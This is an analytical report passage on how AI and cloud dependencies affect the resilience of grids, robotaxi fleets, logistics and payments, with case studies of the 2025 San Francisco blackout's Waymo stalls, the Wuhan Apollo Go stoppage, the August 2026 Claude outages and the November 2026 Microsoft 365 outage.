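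Fewer large forecast errors mean fewer sudden imbalances for the control room to correct. NESO estimates that better forecasts allow it to hold up to 96 MW less generation in reserve in each settlement period, the unit of time used to settle accounts in the British electricity market, and save up to £30 million a year. The forecast runs on Amazon Web Services and has been available more than 99.5% of the time, so it could still be unavailable for up to 44 hours a year. Engineers use the forecast as guidance and it doesn't control equipment, so if it fails, they have less information but power stations keep running.

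Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, lets AI activate control energy by itself. Control energy is power that the operator calls on at short notice to keep supply and demand equal. Swissgrid's Optimizer Autopilot predicts how much the grid will need, then picks the cheapest offers and activates them. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, the system went into live operation in the first half of 2025, and operators regularly check its results.

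Procurement costs fell from 684.5 million francs in 2024 to 462.6 million in 2025. Swissgrid (2026) attributes the drop mainly to better purchasing and the AI system. The AI system's share seems fairly small. Swissinfo puts its savings at €20 million, roughly a tenth of the drop, while Swissgrid's *Jahresbericht 2025* mentions tens of millions of francs.

These figures show that AI can make routine balancing more accurate and cheaper, but not whether it can stop a cascade, which was the subject of the Polish experiment. Tools that relieve overloaded lines by switching others in or out are closer to that task, but there is less evidence for them. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) tested such a method, based on mathematical optimisation, on hourly data from 71 past operating days in Germany. It could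 not establish savings over current practice because it could not fairly compare the method with the operators' own switching. Operators also thought some of the proposed actions were not worth the effort to coordinate.

Computing speed is another obstacle. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) presents a controller for a simulated grid and explains that an overloaded network leaves little time to compute a correction before the disturbance spreads. In a review of switching tools, NESO found existing programs too slow for decisions within the day, particularly programs that use the full alternating-current equations.

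Control rooms have begun to use AI for this kind of problem, but mainly for advice. Viebahn (2025) evaluated how people used GridOptions, a tool for managing congested lines at the Dutch-German operator TenneT and one of the first of its kind in a transmission control room. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* notes that such tools still only provide context and recommendations.

### What the models assume

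Korkali and colleagues removed nodes at random from across the country. A storm or regional power cut takes out neighbouring nodes together, perhaps with the communication lines beside them, and could isolate the control centre. *Multidimensional Resilience for Electrical Power Systems* (2026), a review, finds that researchers have tested one family of digital controls only under partial disruption. Researchers do not yet know how physical damage, lost sensors and unstable control affect one another.

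Defenders of connected control can reply that losing 119 nodes at once is far worse than the single failures operators normally prepare for, and that coupling helped across a range of failure sizes. This addresses how severe the damage is, but not where it is concentrated. A better answer to that problem is to have several control centres, as in Parandehgheibi and colleagues' model, with communication lines that take different routes.

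The Polish experiment also relies on a single control centre, and none of its reported results isolates the effect of losing that centre. If equipment keeps running without a signal, losing the centre should return the grid to the uncontrolled case, *q* = 0, leaving it no better or worse than it was without coupling.

Wrong commands are a more serious problem than missing ones. The simulated controller always has accurate measurements, and equipment always obeys it. When a command is missing, the grid at least keeps its local controls, but a wrong command can cause a failure when nothing else has gone wrong. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (2026) points out that manipulated measurements can corrupt a control room's estimate of the state of the grid. A faulty sensor could presumably do the same. Equipment that can keep running without a signal still has no protection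 against a wrong one. The cause may also be hard to find afterwards. An expert interviewed in Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026) said that most utilities would be unable to trace which information an AI system had used or to explain its actions.

The usual safeguard is to keep a person in charge. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (2026), Khan, the chief strategy officer of the American grid operator PJM, rules out autonomous operation and says that the operator's discretion matters more than ever. VDE (2026) describes GridCompanion, a German control-room assistant that analyses data without intervening in the grid. It runs entirely on local hardware, so it doesn't need a cloud connection. But human approval takes time, and the controller in the Polish experiment issued new orders every simulated minute. Equipment that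 automatically rejects orders outside a safe range would catch some errors much faster, but it would miss wrong orders that fall within that range.

Even a perfect controller may be too slow once a grid has split apart. Titz, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems*, simulated about 1.1 billion double line failures for each of several levels of carbon emissions. When a split leaves an island with too much or too little generation, its frequency changes at a rate of

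*f*₀Δ*P*/(2*E*),

where *f*₀ is the normal 50 hertz, Δ*P* is the imbalance and *E* is the energy stored in the island's spinning machines. An island that is short of 10 gigawatts and has 250 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy loses one hertz per second. Titz and colleagues assume a complete blackout at any faster rate, because emergency load shedding may no longer stabilise the island. A control centre that sends orders once a minute can't help at that point. It has to prevent the split, and the seconds afterwards depend on local equipment and stored energy.

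Wind and solar plants supply less of that stored energy than the conventional plants they replace. In the simulations, as emissions approached zero, blackouts became roughly ten times as frequent without countermeasures. The remedies Titz and colleagues tested were physical: more stored energy, and extra line capacity that traders are not allowed to use. They estimate that enough stored energy to bring the most severe splits back to the reference level would cost about €1.1 billion a year in a fully decarbonised system.

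Operators with good control may also be tempted to use up their safety margin. They normally limit flows so that losing any single line overloads nothing. Under that rule, the three-route grid would carry only 800 MW, and losing the first route would leave 400 MW on each of the others. The AI tool makes 900 MW look safe because it can cut 100 MW when needed. If the operator runs the grid at 900 MW, the city gets more power but also a blackout about once in 170 years that it would not have had at 800 MW. Carrying on without the signal is then less safe than never having had the tool. NESO's smaller reserve raises the same issue on a modest scale. The operator can keep most of the benefit by returning to the old limits whenever the tool is unreachable, which in this example means finding another 100 MW for the city or asking it to use less.

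## The view that the capacity of the fallback decides

Equipment can keep running without its signal only for a while, because a person or another system still has to make the decisions that the AI used to make. Safety engineers and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, therefore first ask whether the fallback could serve everyone who would need it at once. A delivery firm's two dispatchers can easily reroute one van whose app has crashed. But if the model fails for all eighty vans, and a dispatcher needs three minutes to reroute each one by hand, the two of them will have rerouted only forty after an hour.

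### What automation leaves to people

The three minutes depend on practice, which operators no longer get once their work is automated. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with process plants and aircraft. Designers who consider people unreliable automate what they can and leave people the rest. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

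Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't closely watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Taking over from the machine is harder still. An operator who runs a plant by hand every day knows how it responds and needs only a few well-timed adjustments, while one who is out of practice tends to overcorrect. The daily operator also knows what the plant has been doing for the last hour, but somebody called in after an alarm has to work that out first. Since operators of an automated plant take over when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than before and have had less chance to keep it. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators almost never get to practise.

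She also warned that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators wouldn't have those skills. Studies of AI tools have since found signs of both problems. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop.

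The evidence on people who never learned the skill comes from *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), an experiment by Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues. They gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students a chatbot for mathematics practice. When they took it away, those students scored 17% lower in an exam than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm, so the loss depends on how people use the tool. Neither study involved dispatchers or grid controllers, but if lack of practice doubled the dispatchers' time to six minutes a van, they would reroute only twenty vans in the first hour.

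### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), the utility PG&E said the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. The worker doesn't drive the car. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog. Waymo had adopted the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and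 they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller timeline in a filing on 30 January. For the first few hours, the cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals. At about 5 p.m., requests to the remote staff rose well above their usual volume, and the staff fell behind. (Waymo did not explain in the filing why requests rose only then, although the sun set at about that time.) Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park the cars or call them back to its depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

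Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to fetch the remaining cars. Some stops were unrelated to dark signals, so the total overstates that problem. San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a city hearing on 2 March, but it appears to have counted stops as cars.

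A few badly placed cars did much of the harm. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a company representative, speaking at a regulator's conference in January, acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. More details emerged at the March hearing. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them the substation fire.

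The backups for the remote staff were overloaded too. City dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one call was on hold for 53 minutes. One stranded passenger told Fortune (2025) that he gave up on customer support after about three minutes and walked home. Waymo had already started recalling cars at about 3 p.m. because some of its own facilities had lost power, so the blackout also affected the places where the cars were supposed to go. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and emergency workers moved at least two of them while also dealing with the blackout.

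The role of mobile networks remains unsettled. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout had knocked out cellular service, and experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with remote staff. Waymo's account of a backlog of requests makes this unlikely to be the main cause, because a backlog can form only if requests get through. But the company didn't mention mobile networks in its January filing, and published accounts of the March hearing don't establish whether some cars also lost their connection. The remedy depends on the answer, because extra staff would shorten a backlog but couldn't help a car with no signal.

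Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The published record mostly supports him. The requests do not seem to have been the rare, hard cases that worried Bainbridge, since each was for a person to confirm something the car could usually determine on its own. The staff's skill probably mattered less than the number of cars that needed help at the same time.

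### Why double the usual staff can be too few

Waymo has not published how many requests it received that day. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. The numbers in the following example are therefore invented.

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars normally sends 160 requests an hour, and each takes a remote worker 1.5 minutes. That is 240 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep four people busy. The company employs eight to be safe. A blackout then raises the rate to 400 requests an hour, which needs

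400 × 1.5 / 60 = 10 staff.

The eight workers can answer only 320 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by 80 an hour. After two hours, 160 cars are waiting, and a new request has to wait 160/320 of an hour, or 30 minutes, for an answer that takes a minute and a half. If the request rate then fell back to normal, the eight workers would need another hour to clear the backlog. Ten workers would keep up only on average, and a queue would still form whenever several requests arrived together.

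Eight workers looked like more than enough because unrelated problems tend to average out. If each car gets into difficulty independently of the others, more than eight will need help at once only about 2% of the time. The averaging improves with size, so a fleet four times as large would need only about 24 workers for the same protection, not 32. A company can therefore save money by sharing one pool of staff among several cities.

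A shared pool can even help when the blackout hits a single city. If four such fleets share 24 workers, the three unaffected cities need twelve and the blacked-out city needs ten, so the pool is large enough. But if a faulty update or a network failure raises requests to 400 an hour in each of the four cities, the company needs 40 workers and has 24. A fallback sized for scattered faults is adequate only when few users need it at once, and a shared cause makes many need it together. Spare cloud servers can run short for the same reason.

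Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. At 1.5 minutes a request, which is again an invented figure, 70 people could answer 2,800 requests an hour, slightly fewer than one per car. If each of the 829 cars in the blackout area had asked for help four times an hour, they would have sent over 3,300 requests an hour, more than the worldwide staff could answer even if they had ignored every other city.

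A backlog can also slow the staff who are clearing it. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stalled cars were blocking one another, so the staff might have had to free them in a particular order. He added that managing the queue poorly could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. In the example, if gridlock lengthens each request from 1.5 to 2 minutes, eight workers can answer only 240 an hour. The backlog then grows by 160 requests an hour instead of 80, and after two hours a new request waits 80 minutes instead of 30.

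### Other fleets that stopped in 2026

A second large stoppage, in Wuhan, China, probably had a different cause. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the city's roads. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road and whose twenty-minute trip took nearly two hours. No one answered the customer service line, and after half an hour a recorded message gave the cause as a "network issue". Videos showed that other drivers had run into some of the stopped cars, although police reported no injuries.

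Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. The police blamed a "system failure". FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed what caused the outage or what it had fixed. If Zhu is right, a hundred more remote workers would have made no difference, because the cars could not have reached them. The only useful fallback would have been inside each car, such as the ability to pull over safely without help. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) quoted industry analysts as saying that the outage may have triggered a "safe stop" function whose designers had not allowed for many cars stopping at once. A car that cannot drive reliably may well be safer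 stopping in its lane than continuing, but a hundred stopped cars can block a city's main roads.

Recovery took much longer than in San Francisco. Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day and did not return until August, when it reopened only in outlying districts. FintecDaily found that users could get rides in one of these districts, but no cars were available in another. China also stopped issuing new robotaxi licences, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*, and allowed them again in July. The four-month gap therefore reflects regulation and repairs to the system more than the time it took to restart the cars.

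Waymo had further trouble in San Francisco on 4 July, when traffic after a fireworks show trapped dozens of its cars. The Next Web reported in *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) that several ran out of charge. The batteries held enough for ordinary driving but not for hours in a jam, and cars stuck together were likely to run low at the same time. Remote staff can't recharge a car, so the fallback was a tow truck that had to get through the same traffic.

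Waymo handled a storm on 18 November differently. It tracked the weather, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at about 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) describes two disabled or stuck cars, and Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, mentions several. Both counts are far lower than December's, but a forecast storm is easier to prepare for than a substation fire, and flooded streets are a different problem from dark signals. Still, taking cars off the road before they need help reduces demand on the fallback without requiring more staff. In December, Waymo did not stop taking passengers until about 55 minutes after the requests surged.

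### Letting the cars decide

After the blackout, Waymo mainly reduced how often its cars would request remote help. Its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross dark signals with fewer requests. The company also added an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests so it can act sooner. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, went further at the March hearing, saying that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo's representatives declined to say when the company would increase its capacity to respond.

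In the invented example, if the cars settled three in every five of their questions themselves, the 400 requests an hour would fall to 160, and eight workers could handle them in half their time. A fallback inside the car also grows with the fleet, since every new car brings its own. This supports the view that capacity decides, but it also shows that it is a mistake to measure capacity only by counting staff, because a service can also fix an overloaded fallback by reducing how often it needs it.

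Waymo's remedy also relies on connected control, because the cars have to receive the message that an outage is under way. If the mobile network fails before the message arrives, a car will presumably keep asking for confirmation from people it can't reach. Waymo has not explained what happens then. A wrong message or an error in the rule for crossing dark signals could also affect every car in the region at once. If cars crossing without human confirmation misjudged one dark signal in a thousand, which is again an invented rate, they would make seven misjudgements in 7,000 crossings.

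The cars' record in other unusual conditions gives some reason for caution. In June 2026, Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported a recall of Waymo cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways in November after further similar incidents. According to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, the company's own analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. These reports can both be true because an average over millions of ordinary miles mostly reflects conditions that the software handles well. The construction-zone incidents involve the same difficulty of judging a road that no longer matches the usual pattern, though they did not result from the blackout update.

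But asking a person is not always safer. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but this one followed it. The companies haven't released figures on how many mistakes remote staff catch or introduce, so it is unclear whether the cars are more dangerous when they decide alone.

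Regulators are also moving towards local decisions. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the Wuhan stoppage, describes a draft national standard under which a car must reach a safe outcome on its own when communications are unstable or remote help fails. S&P Global's *Mainland China drafts mandatory safety standards for autonomous driving systems* gives July 2027 as the planned start date. In California, Waymo argued in its January filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's rulemaking. It also opposed a required response time for customer support, because staffing needs will change as fleets grow and cars improve.

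Koopman told Insurance Journal (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators should demand "some sort of proof" that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Smith and Matthew Wansley, another law professor, have called for emergency planning that covers lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and too few retrieval crews. Wansley also wants robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. A realistic drill would have to disable the traffic lights, phone signal and depot power on the same evening, while the fire department is busy elsewhere.

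## How much of logistics, payments and grid operation waits on cloud AI

Most of the AI in logistics, payments and grid operation would fail less visibly than a robotaxi, which stops in public when it loses remote help. Some of it could be down for a day before a customer noticed. An outage at an AI provider can harm an essential service only if the service uses a model on that provider's computers, needs the model's output before the outage ends, and has no adequate substitute.

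A firm's use of AI is weak evidence that it depends on cloud AI. Banks, hauliers and utilities have long trained machine learning models on past records to do one job, such as estimating the chance that a card payment is fraudulent. These models are usually small enough to run on the firm's own servers. Most users of large language models, which can read and write almost any kind of text, rent them instead. A bank that scores every payment with its own model could keep doing so even if every hosted chatbot went down.

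### Which jobs can wait

The table compares nine jobs. Except for the named grid systems, the entries are estimates based on the nature of each job rather than survey results, and individual firms differ.

| Job | Kind of AI and stage | Where it usually runs | How long it can wait | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery routing | Optimisation and older machine learning, in live use | Own servers or cloud | Minutes by day, hours overnight | The last plan, a simpler planner, dispatchers |
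| Warehouse robots and sorting | Older machine learning, in live use | On site | Seconds | Picking by hand, at lower volume |
| Customs paperwork | Language models that read invoices and draft declarations, fairly new | Cloud | Hours | Clerks |
| Fraud scoring | Older machine learning, in live use | Bank's or card processor's systems, sometimes on rented servers | About a second | Fixed rules and spending limits |
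| Identity checks on new customers | Image-matching models, in live use | Often a supplier's cloud | Hours | Staff who inspect documents |
| Customer service | Language models, in live use | Cloud | Minutes | Call-centre staff |
| Load and renewable forecasts | Older machine learning, in live use | Own servers or cloud (Britain's solar forecast uses Amazon's) | About an hour | The previous forecast or another supplier's |
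| Planning of grid maintenance outages | Optimisation, partly in trials | Own servers or cloud | Days | Engineers with existing programs |
| Control-room assistants | Mixed, in early use | Varies (Germany's GridCompanion runs locally) | Hours, while they only advise | Operators' own judgement |

Engineers tend to run the most time-sensitive jobs on nearby hardware. A card terminal needs an answer in about a second, and a warehouse robot may need one sooner. A hosted language model can take several seconds to reply even when it is working normally, so it suits neither job. If this pattern holds, firms can temporarily do without most of the AI they rent. The pattern could weaken as hosted models get faster and firms trust them with more urgent work.

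In fraud scoring, what the processor does without its model matters as much as how heavily it depends on it. Suppose a processor handles a million payments an hour, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. If its model stops 700 of the frauds and simple rules would stop 400, using the rules for an hour would let through 300 more and increase fraud losses. If the processor instead declined every payment it couldn't score, it would turn away 999,000 legitimate ones, which amounts to a payments outage.

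Customer service is the clearest case of a job that runs in the cloud and can't wait long. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 enquiries an hour, its chatbot settles 700, and it employs enough staff for the other 300. If the chatbot fails, the staff face more than three times their usual work. Payments still go through, but a customer who needs to block a stolen card may have to wait behind people asking about opening hours.

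Even work that can wait builds up during an outage. Suppose a customs broker's hosted model drafts 100 declarations an hour and has capacity for 125. A seven-hour outage leaves 700 undrafted. Once service returns, the model can clear only 25 of these an hour on top of new work, so it needs 28 hours to catch up. If clerks can draft 40 an hour during the outage, the backlog is 420 and takes about 17 hours to clear. Perishable goods such as strawberries can't wait that long, though car parts probably can.

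The AI systems now used in grid operation mostly forecast or advise. If Britain's solar forecast stopped updating, the control room would still have the last one, which would become less accurate as the clouds moved. Swiss operators could presumably choose control-energy offers themselves, as they did before 2025, at a higher price. For now, the grid therefore seems the least vulnerable of the three sectors to an outage at a language-model provider.

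Official inventories could miss some of the dependence on cloud AI. In their 2026 survey of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa and colleagues warn about "shadow AI", tools that staff use without approval or documentation. Staff at infrastructure companies could, for example, ask a public chatbot to help find a fault, write code or analyse an incident. A chatbot outage might therefore slow work even in a control room that has no approved language model.

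### The Claude outages of August 2026

The AI providers' own failures give some idea of how long a customer has to manage alone. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, lists an outage of Google's Gemini and a series of August outages at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Four of the August incidents show how much such failures vary:

- On 5 August, several Claude models returned errors at a raised rate for about seven hours, according to IsDown's *Degraded performance of multiple models* (2026).
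- On 16 August, a problem with logins and performance shut users out for 39 minutes, as IsDown's *Service disruption on Claude services* (2026) records.
- On 18 August, errors affected several models and then mainly one, Claude Opus 5. IsDown's *Degraded performance for multiple models* (2026) puts the impact between 16:11 and 18:23 UTC.
- On 24 August, errors rose again from 04:50 to 07:36 UTC, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). The company announced within about forty minutes that it had identified the cause, but its notice doesn't name it.

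Together these incidents lasted about 12.6 hours, or 1.7% of the month. That figure measures time with trouble, not the share of requests that failed. IsDown, which tracks the status of online services, labelled the seven-hour incident "minor" and the 39-minute one "major". The labels make sense if most requests still got through on 5 August. A customer whose software retries failed requests may cope better with seven hours of occasional errors than with 39 minutes without any service.

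These figures depend heavily on how long a job can wait. On the pessimistic assumption that every request failed throughout all four incidents, a job that can't wait at all would have lost 12.6 hours. A job that can wait an hour without harm would have lost about 9 hours, and one that can wait four hours would have lost 3, all on 5 August. A fallback that lasted eight hours would have covered every incident. These figures include only the time until the model returns, so the customs broker's backlog would add to them.

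The effect of an outage also depends on the time of day. The errors on 24 August began shortly before 10 p.m. in California, when many American offices were closed, but in the late morning in India. Outlook Business' *Claude users reported problems across Chat, Code, the app and API* cites complaints to Downdetector, a site where users report outages. About 41% concerned Claude Code, a programming tool, 31% the chat service and 19% the app. The complaints suggest that the failure interrupted programmers and office workers most, but they don't capture failures in automated systems, such as customs software that calls Claude.

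None of these accounts mentions an interrupted delivery network, payment system or power grid. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026), an entry on an outage in July, classifies the failure as one of a commercial service rather than critical infrastructure, with no significant harm reported. An AI system generated that classification, which accounts for what failed but not for who was relying on it. A commercial service becomes part of critical infrastructure when a hospital or a port can't work without it, and the provider may not know that this has happened.

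### Do users overload the next provider?

When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble on 3 September 2026, one possible explanation was that users of the first assistant to fail had moved to the others and overloaded them. Simple arithmetic shows when this could happen. If the failed provider normally handles *A* requests an hour, a rival handles *B*, and a fraction *m* of the failed provider's requests moves to that rival, the rival's load grows by the proportion

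*mA*/*B*.

Suppose a failed provider and its rival normally handle the same number of requests, and the rival is running at 70% of its capacity. If a fifth of the failed provider's requests move to the rival, its load rises to 84%. About 43% would have to move to push it to full capacity. But if the rival normally handles only a third as many requests, the same fifth adds 60% to its load and takes it to 112% of capacity. The explanation therefore works best when a small provider fails shortly after a large one. It works poorly in the reverse order, since even all of a small provider's users may add little to a large provider's load.

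A person whose AI assistant stops working may try another or wait, but a company's program with a backup provider already configured can redirect all its requests within seconds. Most application developers reportedly keep such a backup. If 60% of the requests at the failed provider switched automatically to an equal-sized rival, the rival's load would also reach 112%. The backups that protect each customer could therefore spread the failure, particularly if many customers chose the same provider.

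The August incidents can be used to test this. A rival that has trouble 2% of the time for unrelated reasons should, on average, have trouble for about 15 minutes of those 12.6 hours. If the overlap lasted several hours, the rival's traffic records would show whether a surge came before its errors. Anthropic's notice of 24 August lists times and affected products but no traffic figures. Downdetector is a poor substitute because it counts complaints rather than requests.

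Traffic moving from one AI provider could plausibly help bring down another, but this is unproven. The effect is much better documented within a single company. At Microsoft, traffic that moved from one service helped bring down another.

### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft 365, a package of office services, failed for customers around the world. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) gives the official duration as 23 hours and 50 minutes, although Redmond's own email began to arrive again after nearly 18 hours. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* reports that some users had partial or intermittent access and that the severity varied by region and connection method.

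The failure began in the gateway servers that connect users to their mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that a July update introduced a defect that could exhaust a server's processor and memory under heavy load. The defect was worse on machines with many processor cores, and Microsoft had mostly load-tested machines with fewer. The update ran without trouble for more than three months.

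Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that exposed the defect: maintenance had reduced available capacity, traffic from Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, had shifted to the Exchange gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. According to Constantin, nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. These combined conditions were within normal operating limits, so the gateways should have handled the load without the defect.

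A rough example shows how they could look safe and still fail. Suppose the servers would normally run at 60% of capacity at that hour, and that the Teams traffic added a quarter to the load. With 14% of the servers missing, the rest would have to run at

60% × 1.25 / 0.86 ≈ 87%.

Servers running at 87% of capacity have a margin in theory, but if the defect made some freeze at that load and a tenth of those still running stopped, the rest would be at 97% and more likely to freeze too. Constantin reports that more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive within two hours. In the example, the remaining fifth of the original servers would then face nearly four times the load they could carry. This helps explain why servers that came back online immediately failed again under the waiting traffic.

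The incident was therefore a cascade, in which each frozen server pushed its load onto the next, but it also had a common cause, a defect the servers shared. Either one alone would probably have done much less damage, because the defect had been harmless for months and healthy servers could have absorbed the extra traffic. This complicates the case for connected control, since redirecting traffic away from a struggling server is normally the right response, but here it carried the overload to servers with the same hidden weakness.

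Microsoft listed fourteen kinds of affected service, including Copilot, its AI assistant. Deutscher (2026), in *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide*, explains that the Copilot and Teams features that failed relied on data from users' mailboxes. The AI model may have been working normally, but it couldn't access the emails it was supposed to summarise.

Most of the reported harm came from the loss of email. ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026) reports that city employees in Austin, Texas, couldn't send or receive email. Baltimore's email was delayed, but its city services operated normally, and a Toronto hospital network said patient care was unaffected. Britain's Supreme Court received no email, but its online portal and contact forms still worked. These institutions had other ways to do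 their essential work, which seem to have been enough, at least on the first day.

During the outage, some organisations went back to fax machines and at least one European bond repurchase stopped, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Hours-Long Microsoft Outage Disrupts Businesses, Governments Globally* (2026). Deutscher reports that the shipping company Maersk and the stock exchange operator Euronext had trouble with communications, which is much less serious than idle ships or a closed market. Britain's National Pharmacy Association warned that prescriptions might take longer. Lost messages could plausibly explain each of these problems, and none of the accounts attributes one to the loss of Copilot.

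The role of identity systems is less clear. During the outage, Microsoft reported progress after patching a component for "authentication/routing configuration", which suggests that some requests failed while it was checking users' identities or deciding where to send the requests. In its final report, Microsoft attributed the outage to the overloaded gateways. People seem to have been locked out mainly because the gateway didn't respond, rather than because Microsoft had lost its records of who they were. The two problems look the same to a user at the login page, but an identity system failure could also have blocked programs unrelated to email.

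According to ABC News, the AI company Anthropic said that the outage had also affected some Claude services. Claude might have lost access to customers' mailboxes, or some customers might have been unable to receive login emails, but both are guesses. Either way, the failure spread from ordinary cloud software to AI, while people usually worry about the reverse.

In an earlier incident, on 13 February 2026, Copilot alone failed for 28 minutes after engineers managed traffic to deal with a configuration problem. According to Microsoft's *MO1231810* (2026), only people trying to use Copilot were affected. Email therefore kept working without Copilot, whereas Copilot depended on the email system in November. Neither incident shows what a day without Copilot would do to an office that had reorganised its work around it. The February failure was too short, and in November an office without email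 had little for Copilot to do.

Customers who ran Exchange on their own computers kept their email. Microsoft says the defect affected only a configuration that it used for Exchange Online, so this isn't an entirely fair comparison of local and cloud systems. Running a different configuration protected the local customers, and it could also protect cloud customers from a fault in the local version.

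*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes other failures in the same week, including at JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the American aviation regulator, that also seemed to come from ordinary causes such as routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The Trump administration said that nothing linked the latest outages. AI may still have contributed indirectly to failures of this kind, because as AI tools find more security holes, companies hurry to patch them, and hurried patches can cause new faults. The article raises this as a general concern rather than an explanation of any one outage, and Microsoft's defect had been in place since July. If the concern is justified, AI could make essential services less reliable even at companies that never use a hosted model.

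### The thin record of AI-driven cascades

Researchers have found little direct evidence of failures that spread from AI through infrastructure. Thapa and colleagues sorted 226 sources, mostly from 2015 to January 2026, into groups by the kinds of risk they covered, and a source could fall into several groups. Of these, 157 covered new capabilities for attackers and defenders, while only 23, about a tenth, covered failures spreading from one system to another. Thapa and colleagues call the evidence on such spread "comparatively sparse" and say this is because cascades between sectors are hard to observe and confirm. They warn that their counts measure how much researchers have written about a risk, not how often it occurs.

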